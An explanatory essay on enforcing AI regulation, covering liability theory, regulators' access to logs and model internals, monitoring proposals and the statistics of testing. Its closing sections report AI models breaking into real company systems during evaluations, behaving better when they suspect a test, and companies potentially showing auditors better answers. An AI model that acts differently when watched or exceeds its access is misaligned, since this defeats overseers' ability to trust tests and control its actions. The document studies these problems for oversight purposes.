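# Why regulators govern AI after the fact: watching deployed systems and getting access to model internals

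## When a regulator can act, and what it needs to see

AI regulation consists of the laws that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and the public bodies that apply those laws. Once the rules are written, they have to be enforced, which means finding out whether companies follow them and acting when they do not. Most enforcement against AI companies starts only after a system is in use and something has gone wrong.

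A provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses one in its own work or service. Suppose a lender puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about loans and suggest products. The lender is the deployer, and the AI company whose model runs the chatbot is the provider. Suppose also that the chatbot may treat two groups of customers differently, for example by steering people with foreign-sounding names towards more expensive loans.

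### Three moments

A regulator can act before release, while a system runs, or after harm.

Ex ante regulation means rules or checks that apply before release, such as licensing or mandatory testing. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans social scoring systems, so a company that sells one breaks the law even if no one has been harmed yet.

Under continuous supervision, a regulator routinely oversees a company's operations without waiting to suspect a breach, as bank and nuclear supervisors do. For digital systems, this is still largely a proposal. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) suggests, for instance, that regulators might watch systems in real time during an election to catch illegal misinformation about polling places.

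Ex post enforcement is action a regulator takes after a suspected breach or harm, such as an investigation, a fine or a withdrawal order. A financial regulator acts ex post when it looks at who received loans from a lender's algorithm and asks why one group did worse.

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes the stage a rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance. For example, a ban on using certain data in training targets an early stage, but a regulator may look at the training data only after borrowers complain. So enforcement can come late even when an early rule exists, because nobody has checked compliance until then.

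Gillis and colleagues think that algorithms offer an unusually good chance to check early. A finished algorithm is a mathematical object that a regulator can test before it is used on customers, whereas a human loan officer's policy is mostly in the officer's head. Waiting for results can also be unfair, because defaults depend on who applies and how the economy does, so a regulator that judges only by outcomes may punish a lender for bad luck. They concede that an early check may require access to the training data and an evaluation of a very complex process, while outcomes are often easy to measure, so a regulator short of money may prefer to wait. Their main example, a credit model, is also a fairly easy case because it does one job. A chatbot accepts any sentence a customer can type, so nobody can test every input in advance.

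### The steps of a case

An enforcement case runs through five steps: detect, investigate, prove, remedy, check compliance.

A customer's complaint or a journalist's experiment might reveal a problem with the lender's chatbot. Detection is hard because each customer sees only their own conversation, not what the chatbot offered other people. To investigate, the regulator collects records and runs tests. It will also want non-technical material. Cohen and colleagues list internal messages, staff training documents and maps of who can overrule whom, since these show how a company weighed one goal against another.

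To move from suspicion to a remedy, the regulator has to prove that the difference in treatment is real, that the system produced it, that a rule forbids it, and that this particular company is responsible. The remedy may be a fine, or an order to change the chatbot or take it down. Somebody then has to check that the company obeyed, which is difficult with AI because providers update models and deployers rewrite instructions. A chatbot that passed a test in June may behave differently by September.

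### What there is to see, and who has it

The chatbot is built around a model, whose behaviour is determined by its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The provider normally keeps these on its own servers, unless it has published them for anyone to download. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer never sees ("recommend our fixed-rate loan first"), which in this case the lender wrote. Tools let the model do things beyond producing text, such as looking up a credit file, and may belong to the lender or to an outside firm like a credit bureau. Filters block certain questions or answers. The provider usually runs some, and the lender may add its own. Logs are records of what the system received, produced and did. The provider and lender may each keep some, for different lengths of time, or keep very little.

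In many cases, no single party holds the whole system. A financial regulator with full power over a lender could obtain the system prompt and the lender's logs but still have no way to get the model's weights.

How much an investigator can see comes in three rough grades.

*Black-box access* means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. The investigator writes several hundred pairs of loan enquiries, identical except for the customer's name, and compares the answers. Participants at a workshop held by Cohen and colleagues thought that black-box access could largely settle whether social media advertising discriminates, provided that platforms have a duty to facilitate the tests. However, such tests can show a gap between groups without showing its cause.

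*Grey-box access* means seeing some of what lies behind the outputs, such as logs, system prompts or output probabilities (the model's numerical scores for each possible next word), but not the full model. With this access, the investigator might find a line in the system prompt that pushes a costly product in certain postcodes. The investigator could also see from the logs how the chatbot treated real customers.

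*White-box access* means being able to examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes as it handles an input. The fullest form also includes the training data and code. All of these, together with the configuration, make up the model internals. The investigator could look for a place inside the model where the name alters the loan advice, and check whether the model learned this from old lending records.

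Cohen and colleagues describe a further level, full reproducibility, which requires a snapshot of data, code and operating environment complete enough to repeat the training or to make the running system give exactly the same output again. They would reserve it for very high-stakes cases, such as voting machines and power grids, and for companies that have already cheated an audit. It is expensive, and some of the tools for it may not exist yet. They also warn against fixating on a machine-learning system's source code, which may be a distraction because the answer may lie in the data or the training settings.

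### Shavell's four factors

Economists of law were debating whether to control risks before or after harm long before chatbots existed. The standard treatment, Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, victims sue after harm. Under safety regulation, a public authority sets requirements that apply whether or not harm has occurred. Shavell names four factors that decide between them: who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape suit, and administrative cost.

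The logic is easiest to see in a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if an accident happens. Society wants the company to minimise x + p(x)h. The company, facing only the threat of lawsuits, minimises something smaller:

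x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues, and y is the company's assets, which limit what it can pay. If the possible harm is $100 million, the company has $40 million in assets and the chance of a suit is one in four, the company will take as much care as if the harm were $10 million.

A regulator avoids that problem by directly requiring a level of care. But in the model, the regulator does not know each company's h, so it sets one standard to fit the average. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation works better than lawsuits where q or y is low enough, or where companies are much alike. Where the threat of lawsuits is weakened but still gives companies a useful reason to take care, it is best to use both, with a laxer standard than regulation alone would need.

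Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applied the factors to AI one by one, mostly using the example of a lawyer who copies a false statement from ChatGPT into a brief. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the most powerful models and reached a different conclusion about which way the factors point.

If companies understand their own risks better than the state does, liability has the advantage because it lets them decide which precautions to take. Sarel thinks this is the case with AI, since developers know which precautions are available and what they cost, and the technology changes too fast for officials to keep up. Ramakrishnan agrees that developers know more but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Society relies on developers to discover dangers, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose those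 dangers. Ramakrishnan's argument seems better for new and poorly understood risks. In Shavell's basic model, a company already knows the harm it might do, whereas an AI company has to investigate and can decide not to. For a familiar harm like unequal loan offers, Sarel's argument holds up better.

**Whether the injurer can pay.** Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the harm. A rich AI company could easily pay for a moderate loss like the one suffered by the client of Sarel's careless lawyer. But Shavell noted that even a large firm can often cause harm that is great relative to its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about frontier AI, makes the same point and cites strong evidence of the effect from environmental liability. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take further risks in the hope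 of earning enough to survive it. This factor favours liability for modest harms and early rules for catastrophic ones.

**Whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit.** Victims tend not to sue when harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace, and AI harm can be all three. Sarel points out that a system may have changed by the time a case begins, so the faulty version can no longer be examined. He too finds that this factor favours regulation, unless lawmakers can design a form of liability that avoids the problem.

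Sarel counts administrative cost in favor of liability, because regulation costs money for every company it covers, while lawsuits arise only where there is harm. Sarel adds that AI companies could move their servers to escape a strict country. But lawsuits are expensive too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that about half of the money American courts award in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the government's vaccine injury scheme. This weakens the cost argument for lawsuits, but it doesn't show that safety rules cost less, because it compares two ways of paying victims.

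A regulator that fines a company after the fact partly fits both sides of Shavell's comparison. It is a public body and doesn't need a victim with the money and patience to sue, but the threat of a fine has the same weaknesses as the threat of a lawsuit. If q is the chance that the regulator detects and proves a breach, the formula works as before. When that chance is one in four, a fine of four times the harm would make up for it, but only if the company could pay.

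A regulator that cannot tell which systems are dangerous will write bad early rules, and if it cannot tell afterwards what a system did, its late penalties will deter very little. Poor information is therefore a reason to act late only if it is harder to identify the danger beforehand than to establish who was responsible afterwards.

### Scherer's four words

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that the difficulty of regulating AI begins before release. He described AI research and development as discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque.

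*Discreet* means that the work needs little visible infrastructure. A person can write AI code in a dorm room but can't hide a nuclear plant. *Diffuse* means that the people involved may be far apart and belong to no common organisation. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library to which nine users in at least four countries made nineteen changes on one day in April 2015. *Discrete* means that people build the components separately, at different times, without coordinating, and somebody else later assembles them. *Opaque* means that the inner workings may be secret and hard to reverse-engineer. By contrast, mechanics who never worked for a car's manufacturer understand how its some 30,000 parts fit together.

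Scherer thought these features would make it hard for a regulator even to find out who is creating a risk and where. He saw that they also make it hard for a court to identify the responsible party among many contributors after harm has occurred.

Some of Scherer's four problems apply better today than others. Scherer expected large, visible companies to dominate, and they do at the frontier, where Ramakrishnan describes a handful of firms spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Discreetness and diffuseness are still real difficulties, though, with small developers and freely available models. Discreteness describes the lender's chatbot well, since its model comes from one company and its instructions from another. Opacity probably still applies best. Part of it is a legal choice, since a legislature could require companies to publish their code and specifications, as Scherer suggested.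 Publication would not remove the rest, because a neural network can be hard to explain even for someone who has all its weights.

One explanation for late enforcement is that regulators cannot watch AI systems as they run and cannot easily examine the models behind them, so they learn of a problem and act only once the harm is visible. If this is right, regulators with better access should act earlier. If regulators with good access still wait for harm, the cause is something else, perhaps politics or a shortage of staff.

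## Why regulators cannot watch AI systems as they run

Almost every answer from a chatbot leaves a record, but the records are scattered among several companies and some last only weeks. A regulator with all of them could watch the system as it runs. Instead, regulators mostly see records by asking for them, so they need to know whom to ask and what to ask for.

### Where one loan enquiry leaves records

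Suppose a customer uses her phone to ask the lender's chatbot which loan would suit her. Her message goes to the lender's server, which adds the system prompt and sends both to the provider's model, perhaps through a cloud company that hosts it. The model may use a tool to look up her credit file before it answers. The table follows the enquiry along this route. The providers' retention periods come from May 2026 company documents collected in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while people use them.

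| Where | Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Whether a regulator can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | The chat as the customer saw it | Customer | Until she deletes it | If she complains and attaches it |
| Lender's server | Messages, answers, system prompt, her account | Lender | Depends on the lender's policy and any legal duty to keep logs | On request, if it supervises the lender |
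| Cloud host | Which account called the model and through which region; sometimes the full text | Host, or the lender in its own storage | Largely the lender's choice | Usually through the lender |
| Model provider | Amount of text processed, the lender's account, text kept to detect abuse | Provider | OpenAI: 30 days by default. Google: 90 days, or 60 for certain models | Only with some legal hold over the provider |
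| Credit-file tool | The lookup and its result | Credit bureau | Depends on the bureau's policy | Through a separate request |

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, mapped what each party on such a route knows. Hosts know which businesses use a model, and the businesses that build applications on it know how people use them. The people affected know about the harm but often don't know that AI was involved. The provider has the best technical means of monitoring use, but may know little about its purpose. Developers often can't tell how customers use their models unless the customers tell them, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. That report, from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

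### What stands between a regulator and the records

The most obvious obstacle is volume, because people use AI systems too much for a regulator to read every conversation by hand. If the lender's chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day and a person needs three minutes to read one, reading them all takes 500 hours a day, or more than sixty full-time staff for a single chatbot. Monitoring is still possible because software reads faster than people do. Stein and Dunlop noted in 2024 that some companies were already scanning chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers.

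Privacy law is harder to get around. Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that its privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing. Deleting names may not be enough, because a conversation's time and details can still identify someone.

The legal scholar Rory Van Loo is suspicious of this argument. In *The Missing Regulatory State* (2019), he wrote that opponents of regulation had used privacy to shield businesses such as banks from oversight. He called the tension between regulation and privacy "largely illusory", since monitoring a business is different from spying on a person. That seems right for a pricing formula or a system prompt, but it is less convincing for chat logs, which are both a company's business records and a person's private words. A regulator can't check how a therapy app treats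 its users without learning something about what they told it.

Sometimes the developer has no record of a conversation to share. OpenAI offers business customers zero data retention, under which it does not keep the content of their requests. It would still know roughly how much text the lender's chatbot wrote, because it has to bill for the text processed. The missing record matters less if the lender keeps its own logs. If it doesn't, the only remaining copy of the conversation may be on its customer's phone.

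When someone runs a model on their own hardware, using weights the developer has published, no provider is involved. If a lender does this, its regulator can still question the lender, but a fraudster using a home computer leaves no log with any company that a regulator could approach. Ansari treats such use as a gap in nearly every method he surveys, and adds that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by retraining it. A milder version of the problem occurs in offices, where employees ask chatbots work questions through personal accounts without their employer's knowledge.

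Many providers are also abroad. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe two ways British financial regulators might reach them. A bank that outsources a service must make sure that the supplier cooperates with the regulator and gives it access to relevant data and premises. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which subjects the supplier to annual self-assessments and reviews. But the supplier's home government may object, and Reed and colleagues advise caution where that government doesn't regulate the supplier in a similar way. They also point out that if every country extended its rules to the same few AI companies, the rules would overlap and contradict one another. This would be tolerable in finance, where countries coordinate closely, but much worse for online speech.

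Even a regulator with good access to an AI system may be looking at an old version. Workshop participants, many of whom build or use these systems for a living, told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision, can also change their behaviour without any update as they accumulate interactions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act nevertheless relies largely on reports that companies make before a product reaches the market. Such a report may be accurate when filed but be of little use for knowing what the agent does six months later.

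Behaviour also depends on the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. By late 2025 an improved version was doing much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system then lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Watching it only at Anthropic would have given little warning of these failures.

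The last obstacle is that some harm shows up only across many companies, so a regulator could miss it even after reading every log at one of them. Suppose that the chatbot steers 20% of one group of customers towards an expensive loan and 23% of another group. With 200 customers in each group, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. If fifty lenders use the same model and have the same gap, pooling their records gives 10,000 customers in each group and a standard error of about 0.6 points. The gap is then five times the standard error and almost certainly real. None of the lenders could have found it alone, and neither could a regulator that examined them one at a time. *The Mills Review*, a 2026 study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects risks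 to shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the whole system as firms and consumers hand more decisions to AI.

### Use inside the developer's own company

When a model is on the market, users post its strange answers, researchers test it, and competitors look for faults. None of this happens when a developer uses a model only for its own work. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the EU AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a proposed US federal law treat such use, and found gaps in all four as of January 2026.

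Internal systems deserve at least as much attention as public ones. Developers often work with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have no training to refuse harmful requests. They may also let an internal system read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which no customer's chatbot could do. Companies use these systems to build their next products, so decisions that nobody outside can see affect what the public gets later.

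California and New York both require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. The state doesn't receive the test results behind the summary and has no independent way to check it. Between summaries, a company might retrain a model a little every day, so that a model assessed in January can do things by March that it couldn't do before. Under both laws, each company sets its own criteria for which changes are large enough to disclose.

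The European rules have a similar gap. A provider must submit its detailed safety report on a powerful model when it puts the model on the market. For a model that the company keeps internal, the AI Office mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

The most basic problem is that, in Kwon and Casper's words, "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". The proposed federal law, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights on request. But to make the request, officials must already know that a company has a model the law covers, and only the company has the information they need to determine that, such as how much computing went into training. New York comes closest to a solution by making large developers register and renew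 their registration every two years. The state can use the register to see which companies to watch, but not what systems they run.

Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, so their paper shows what a company could hide, but not whether any company has done so. The weakness they describe is mostly legal, because a developer can log its own employees' use of a model at least as easily as it logs its customers', and a legislature could require it to show those logs to somebody. Logs wouldn't expose every problem, since developers can miss things too. OpenAI, for example, was late to discover its own agents' intrusion into another company's platform in 2026. Kwon and Casper think that, for now, insiders who speak up may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California's law protects some of those insiders, mainly staff who work on the most serious risks, while New York's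 has no equivalent protection.

### How bank examiners and nuclear inspectors watch

Outside technology, regulators commonly monitor companies without first suspecting them of wrongdoing. In *Regulatory Monitors*, Van Loo (2019) found that sixteen of the nineteen largest US federal regulators did a significant amount of this monitoring. In eleven of them, inspectors and examiners made up more than 85% of the combined monitoring and legal staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants all year, and the Federal Reserve does the same with examination teams at the largest banks. The Environmental Protection Agency carried out more than ten thousand on-site inspections a year.

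These officials have powers that police officers lack. An environmental inspector may enter private premises without suspecting anyone, if the visit is part of a neutral general plan. Some monitors can ask a company to change its internal procedures even when it has not clearly broken the law, for instance if its complaint reviews seem likely to miss future violations. They can also burden a company by inspecting it more often.

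One of the three exceptions was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, including those of technology companies. It had very few monitors and no authority to visit companies routinely. For consumer protection, it learned of problems from online complaints, industry conferences and lawyers who watched television for deceptive advertisements. The agency therefore acted after the fact, and its limited monitoring predated modern chatbots by decades. In *The Missing Regulatory State*, though, Van Loo argued that the FTC had monitoring powers it wasn't using, which would mean its limited monitoring was partly a choice.

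Other agencies often got their powers in response to disasters. Congress put inspectors into meat plants after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the filth there in 1906. After the 2008 financial crisis, it gave a new agency the job of routinely examining mortgage servicers and payday lenders. The number of offshore energy inspectors doubled after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Nobody inspects AI companies this way yet, and the reason may simply be that AI hasn't caused a comparable disaster.

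Much of this model carries over to AI. Neither the right to enter without suspicion nor a permanent staff that gets to know one company well depends on the technology. Inspectors don't always have to be on site. Van Loo describes pollution sensors inside factories that transmit continuously, and securities regulators that receive vast numbers of transaction records every day. AI providers already produce a comparable stream of data for billing.

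It is harder to say what the inspector should look for, because AI has few numerical limits to check against. A nuclear inspector can compare a temperature or radiation dose with an agreed engineering limit, and a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio. Rao and colleagues heard repeatedly that nobody had set standards for monitoring AI and that it was often unclear what to measure. The technical standards for the EU AI Act don't yet fill this gap. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they describe ways to measure accuracy without specifying how accurate a system must be before it goes on sale.

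A reactor also stays in one place, while a model may run in several countries at once or, if its weights are public, on anyone's computer. The comparison therefore fits internal use better than public products. A frontier developer has offices, a limited number of employees and a few very valuable systems, which makes it fairly similar to a nuclear plant. Resident inspectors there could learn which models exist and what the company uses them for, and that would break Kwon and Casper's circle even without agreed safety limits. Bank examination suits the lender's chatbot better, because the examiner samples records, asks how the firm checks itself and follows up on anything odd.

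Van Loo reports that offshore inspectors relied on industry representatives to explain the technology to them, and AI inspectors would probably start out in the same position. Cohen and colleagues propose a federal board to oversee the auditors and supervisors of digital systems, and public money for training. The training would cover qualitative skills and working with affected communities as well as technical subjects.

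### Ways to watch AI in use

Several proposals try to give regulators a view of AI systems in use without putting an official behind every conversation.

The least intrusive idea is to report statistical summaries of chats and hide the chats themselves. Rao and colleagues mention Clio, a tool Anthropic developed for its own model. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short description without personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and reports only the groups above a minimum size. Companies have already used this technique to publish findings about how people use their products. Sending such data to the state also has a precedent. Stein and Dunlop note that Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from card companies, which economists use to follow the economy.

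Summaries leave out detail. A summary might show that a tenth of the lender's conversations concern refinancing, but it would show unequal treatment only if somebody had designed it to compare offers between groups. A rare but serious misuse, such as one person looking for help with a weapon, would not appear because it would fall below the minimum size. The company also runs the software, so the regulator has to trust the company or find a way to check it. Summaries are probably best for spotting widespread, undramatic problems like the loan gap, especially if regulators choose the questions and can pool the answers from many firms.

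**Identifiers for AI agents.** When an agent books a flight or moves money, the website it deals with may not know that it is an agent or whose it is. If the agent carried an identifier, investigators could use the website's records to find the company or person responsible. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to extend the existing standard that lets one online service act on a user's behalf at another. All four of the large vendors that Ansari studied can already identify their customers and trace their requests, but there is no common standard. The EU's code of practice for powerful models lists ways to identify systems as possible safeguards but doesn't require companies to adopt them.

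Malicious users can evade identifiers by removing some kinds of marking, such as watermarks in text, or by spreading their activity over many accounts. Honest users who keep their identifiers lose some privacy, because the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal its owner. Identifiers also don't show whether an action was harmful. They make tracing much easier once there is a complaint, so they mainly help with investigation after the fact.

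**Monitoring the computing hardware.** Engineers call running a trained model *inference*. Existing legal thresholds count only the computing used for training. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Yet a model can become more capable during inference, such as by working longer on a problem or trying it many times. Some researchers would therefore have cloud companies keep records of large-scale inference and identify the customers behind it, much as banks identify their clients.

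Ansari rated twenty methods for governing inference by how ready they were. Companies can already count the text each customer processes, because they bill for it. Using protected hardware to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer is perhaps two or three years away. Google's cloud offers suitable machines, but none of the four vendors offers such proof through its ordinary model service. Some models use only a few of their many specialised parts for each request, so a log of the active parts could indicate whether a customer is, for example, writing code. This method is also two or three years away. Measuring the electricity used by each request is still speculative, even though data centres have power meters.

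Fifteen of the twenty methods have some commercial basis today. Ansari's top rating means that a company uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. He finds that the rating holds only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. None of the methods would be adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

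More basically, hardware records show how much computing took place and perhaps which model did it, but not whether the loan advice was fair. Even the record of a request's location usually shows where it entered the cloud company's network, not which machine processed it. These methods suit questions of scale, and could show, for example, that a developer is using an enormous amount of computing on a model it has never announced. Kwon and Casper consider a related rule that would impose legal duties once an internal model had used a set amount of inference computing. They think it would be harder to game than a definition of "extensive" use, though it might be a poor measure of the actual danger.

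The most ambitious proposal is for regulators to use AI themselves. The FCA's review describes as a necessity an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would use AI-enabled tools to monitor the market and detect risks building up across firms. Reed and colleagues want human reviewers to have real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, with a clear route for raising problems and possibly the authority to suspend a system. They think this is feasible only with automation. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can already require online services to let it view some systems in operation, but continuous automated supervision of AI is still a recommendation.

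False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose an automated supervisor checks a million conversations a day, of which 100 involve a real breach. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The regulator then receives about 10,000 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Comparing firms should work better than judging single conversations, because random errors tend to average out over thousands of conversations. The supervisor's consistent errors would not average out, and if the supervisor came from the same few developers as the models it was watching, it might share their blind spots.

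Reed and colleagues also point out that once a firm has to monitor its own system, it can no longer argue that it didn't know about a fault. Evidence of bias that a British bank collects for the FCA could also expose it under data protection law and the EU AI Act. Firms therefore have a reason to keep their monitoring shallow, unless regulators agree on how they will treat firms that look for problems and report them.

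Another objection to any live access to conversations is that the state would be reading private messages. Stein and Dunlop favour much more monitoring, but they warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They compare it with the much-criticised plans to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. A system built to find fraud could be used to find dissidents with a small change to its instructions, and people who suspected this might stop asking such questions.

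The objection is very strong against a live government feed from a general chatbot. It is much weaker against the supervision of a lender, whose loan files bank examiners already read, and it barely applies to token counts or properly aggregated statistics. Stein and Dunlop mention the possible compromise of monitoring use only in businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would cover the lender's chatbot if lending counted as high-risk. It would leave out most of what people say to general-purpose assistants, for which a regulator would still depend on complaints, company reports and its own external tests.

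## What testing from outside misses and what access to internals adds

A regulator that cannot watch a chatbot in use can still test it from outside with little more than an account and a list of questions. This works well for some harms and hardly at all for others, largely because of the numbers involved.

### How many tests it takes

Take a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. Call that rate p. If a tester holds n conversations, picked at random from the kinds that real users have, the chance that none of them shows the harm is

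(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the chance of missing it in every test has to fall to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np must be about 3. Since p is 1 in 100,000, n must be about 300,000. With 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing the harm is only 63%. Yet if the chatbot holds a billion conversations a day, it gives the dangerous advice in about 10,000 of them.

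The same formula can be used to work out what a tester can conclude from a run with no failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n tests all pass is e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a regulator can be fairly confident that the chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. At a billion conversations a day, it could still fail almost a million times daily.

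Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the test conversations are independent and somebody notices the harm when it appears. Testing with 300,000 enquiries that rephrase the same 500 questions provides much less evidence than testing with 300,000 different ones. One person would need roughly nine years to read 300,000 conversations, and software that read them instead would raise false alarms.

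Targeted testing can find a problem with far fewer conversations than random sampling, though. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous advice only when a user mentions an eating disorder, which happens in one conversation in 1,000, and that it then gets it wrong one time in 100. A tester who knew this would need about 300 conversations instead of 300,000. It's hard to know where to look, but complaints, logs or an examination of the model itself might suggest it. A regulator also can't use targeted tests to estimate how often the harm happens in practice unless it knows how common such conversations are.

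*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own transcripts and found three incidents. Preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, then exposed a gap in the scan, which had left out some transcripts that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Someone picking transcripts at random from the 481 million would have had to read more than half of them for a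 95% chance of finding even one of the four.

Even a regulator with strong legal powers couldn't run enough random tests before release to reliably find harms this rare. Unless it guesses where to look, the first evidence will almost inevitably come from use of the deployed system.

Common harms are easier to detect from outside. One lender's records may cover too few customers to confirm that it offers loans to 23% of one group but only 20% of another, but a regulator that writes its own enquiries can send as many as it needs. About 3,000 for each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple script could send them all. A regulator that learns of such a gap only after years of complaints can't reasonably blame a lack of access to the model.

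### Whether the tested system is the one people use

The arithmetic only helps if the tester is testing the system that customers meet, and it may be a different one.

The simplest difference is that a regulator following up a complaint may be testing a later version of the model that caused the harm. The results, good or bad, then don't show how the earlier version behaved.

Testers can have the same model as the deployed product but in a different configuration. A tester who goes straight to the provider gets the model without the lender's system prompt, filters or credit-file tool, any of which may be causing the fault. Sometimes testers change the configuration on purpose. In the evaluations that went wrong at Anthropic, the models ran without the safeguards that come with the released versions, which is standard practice in tests of hacking ability. Such tests measure a model's abilities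 well but don't reliably show how the finished product behaves with users.

A company could also give an auditor better answers than it gives customers. Researchers have shown that an audited party can manipulate evidence this way, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines what an auditor would need to catch it. Even without access to internals, a regulator can send some unannounced enquiries through ordinary accounts and compare the answers with those it gets through the official channel. This works for a public chatbot, but not for a system that only the company's staff can use or one that requires a real customer with a real credit file.

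### Models that suspect a test

The model may also notice signs that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests powerful models before release, published figures on this in December 2026. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. AISI had predicted this in May, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the findings, that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated.

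Chinese models show the same pattern as American ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level.

A model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure doesn't by itself discredit the test. The evidence on behaviour is mixed, but one small experiment found a large effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes placing Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, in an environment built to tempt it into cheating at a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going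 from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But if a regulator's test had the same effect as that line, the regulator would underestimate the problem by a factor of about five, and a larger sample would make it more confident in the wrong estimate.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was right and in the other if it was wrong. A test can therefore make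 a model look worse than it is. Only a company with records of real use can make this comparison, so a regulator that sees just the test results doesn't know in which direction to correct them.

Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside its models, which black-box testers cannot do. It reported that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because a regulator can't adjust a test result knowing only how often the model was suspicious.

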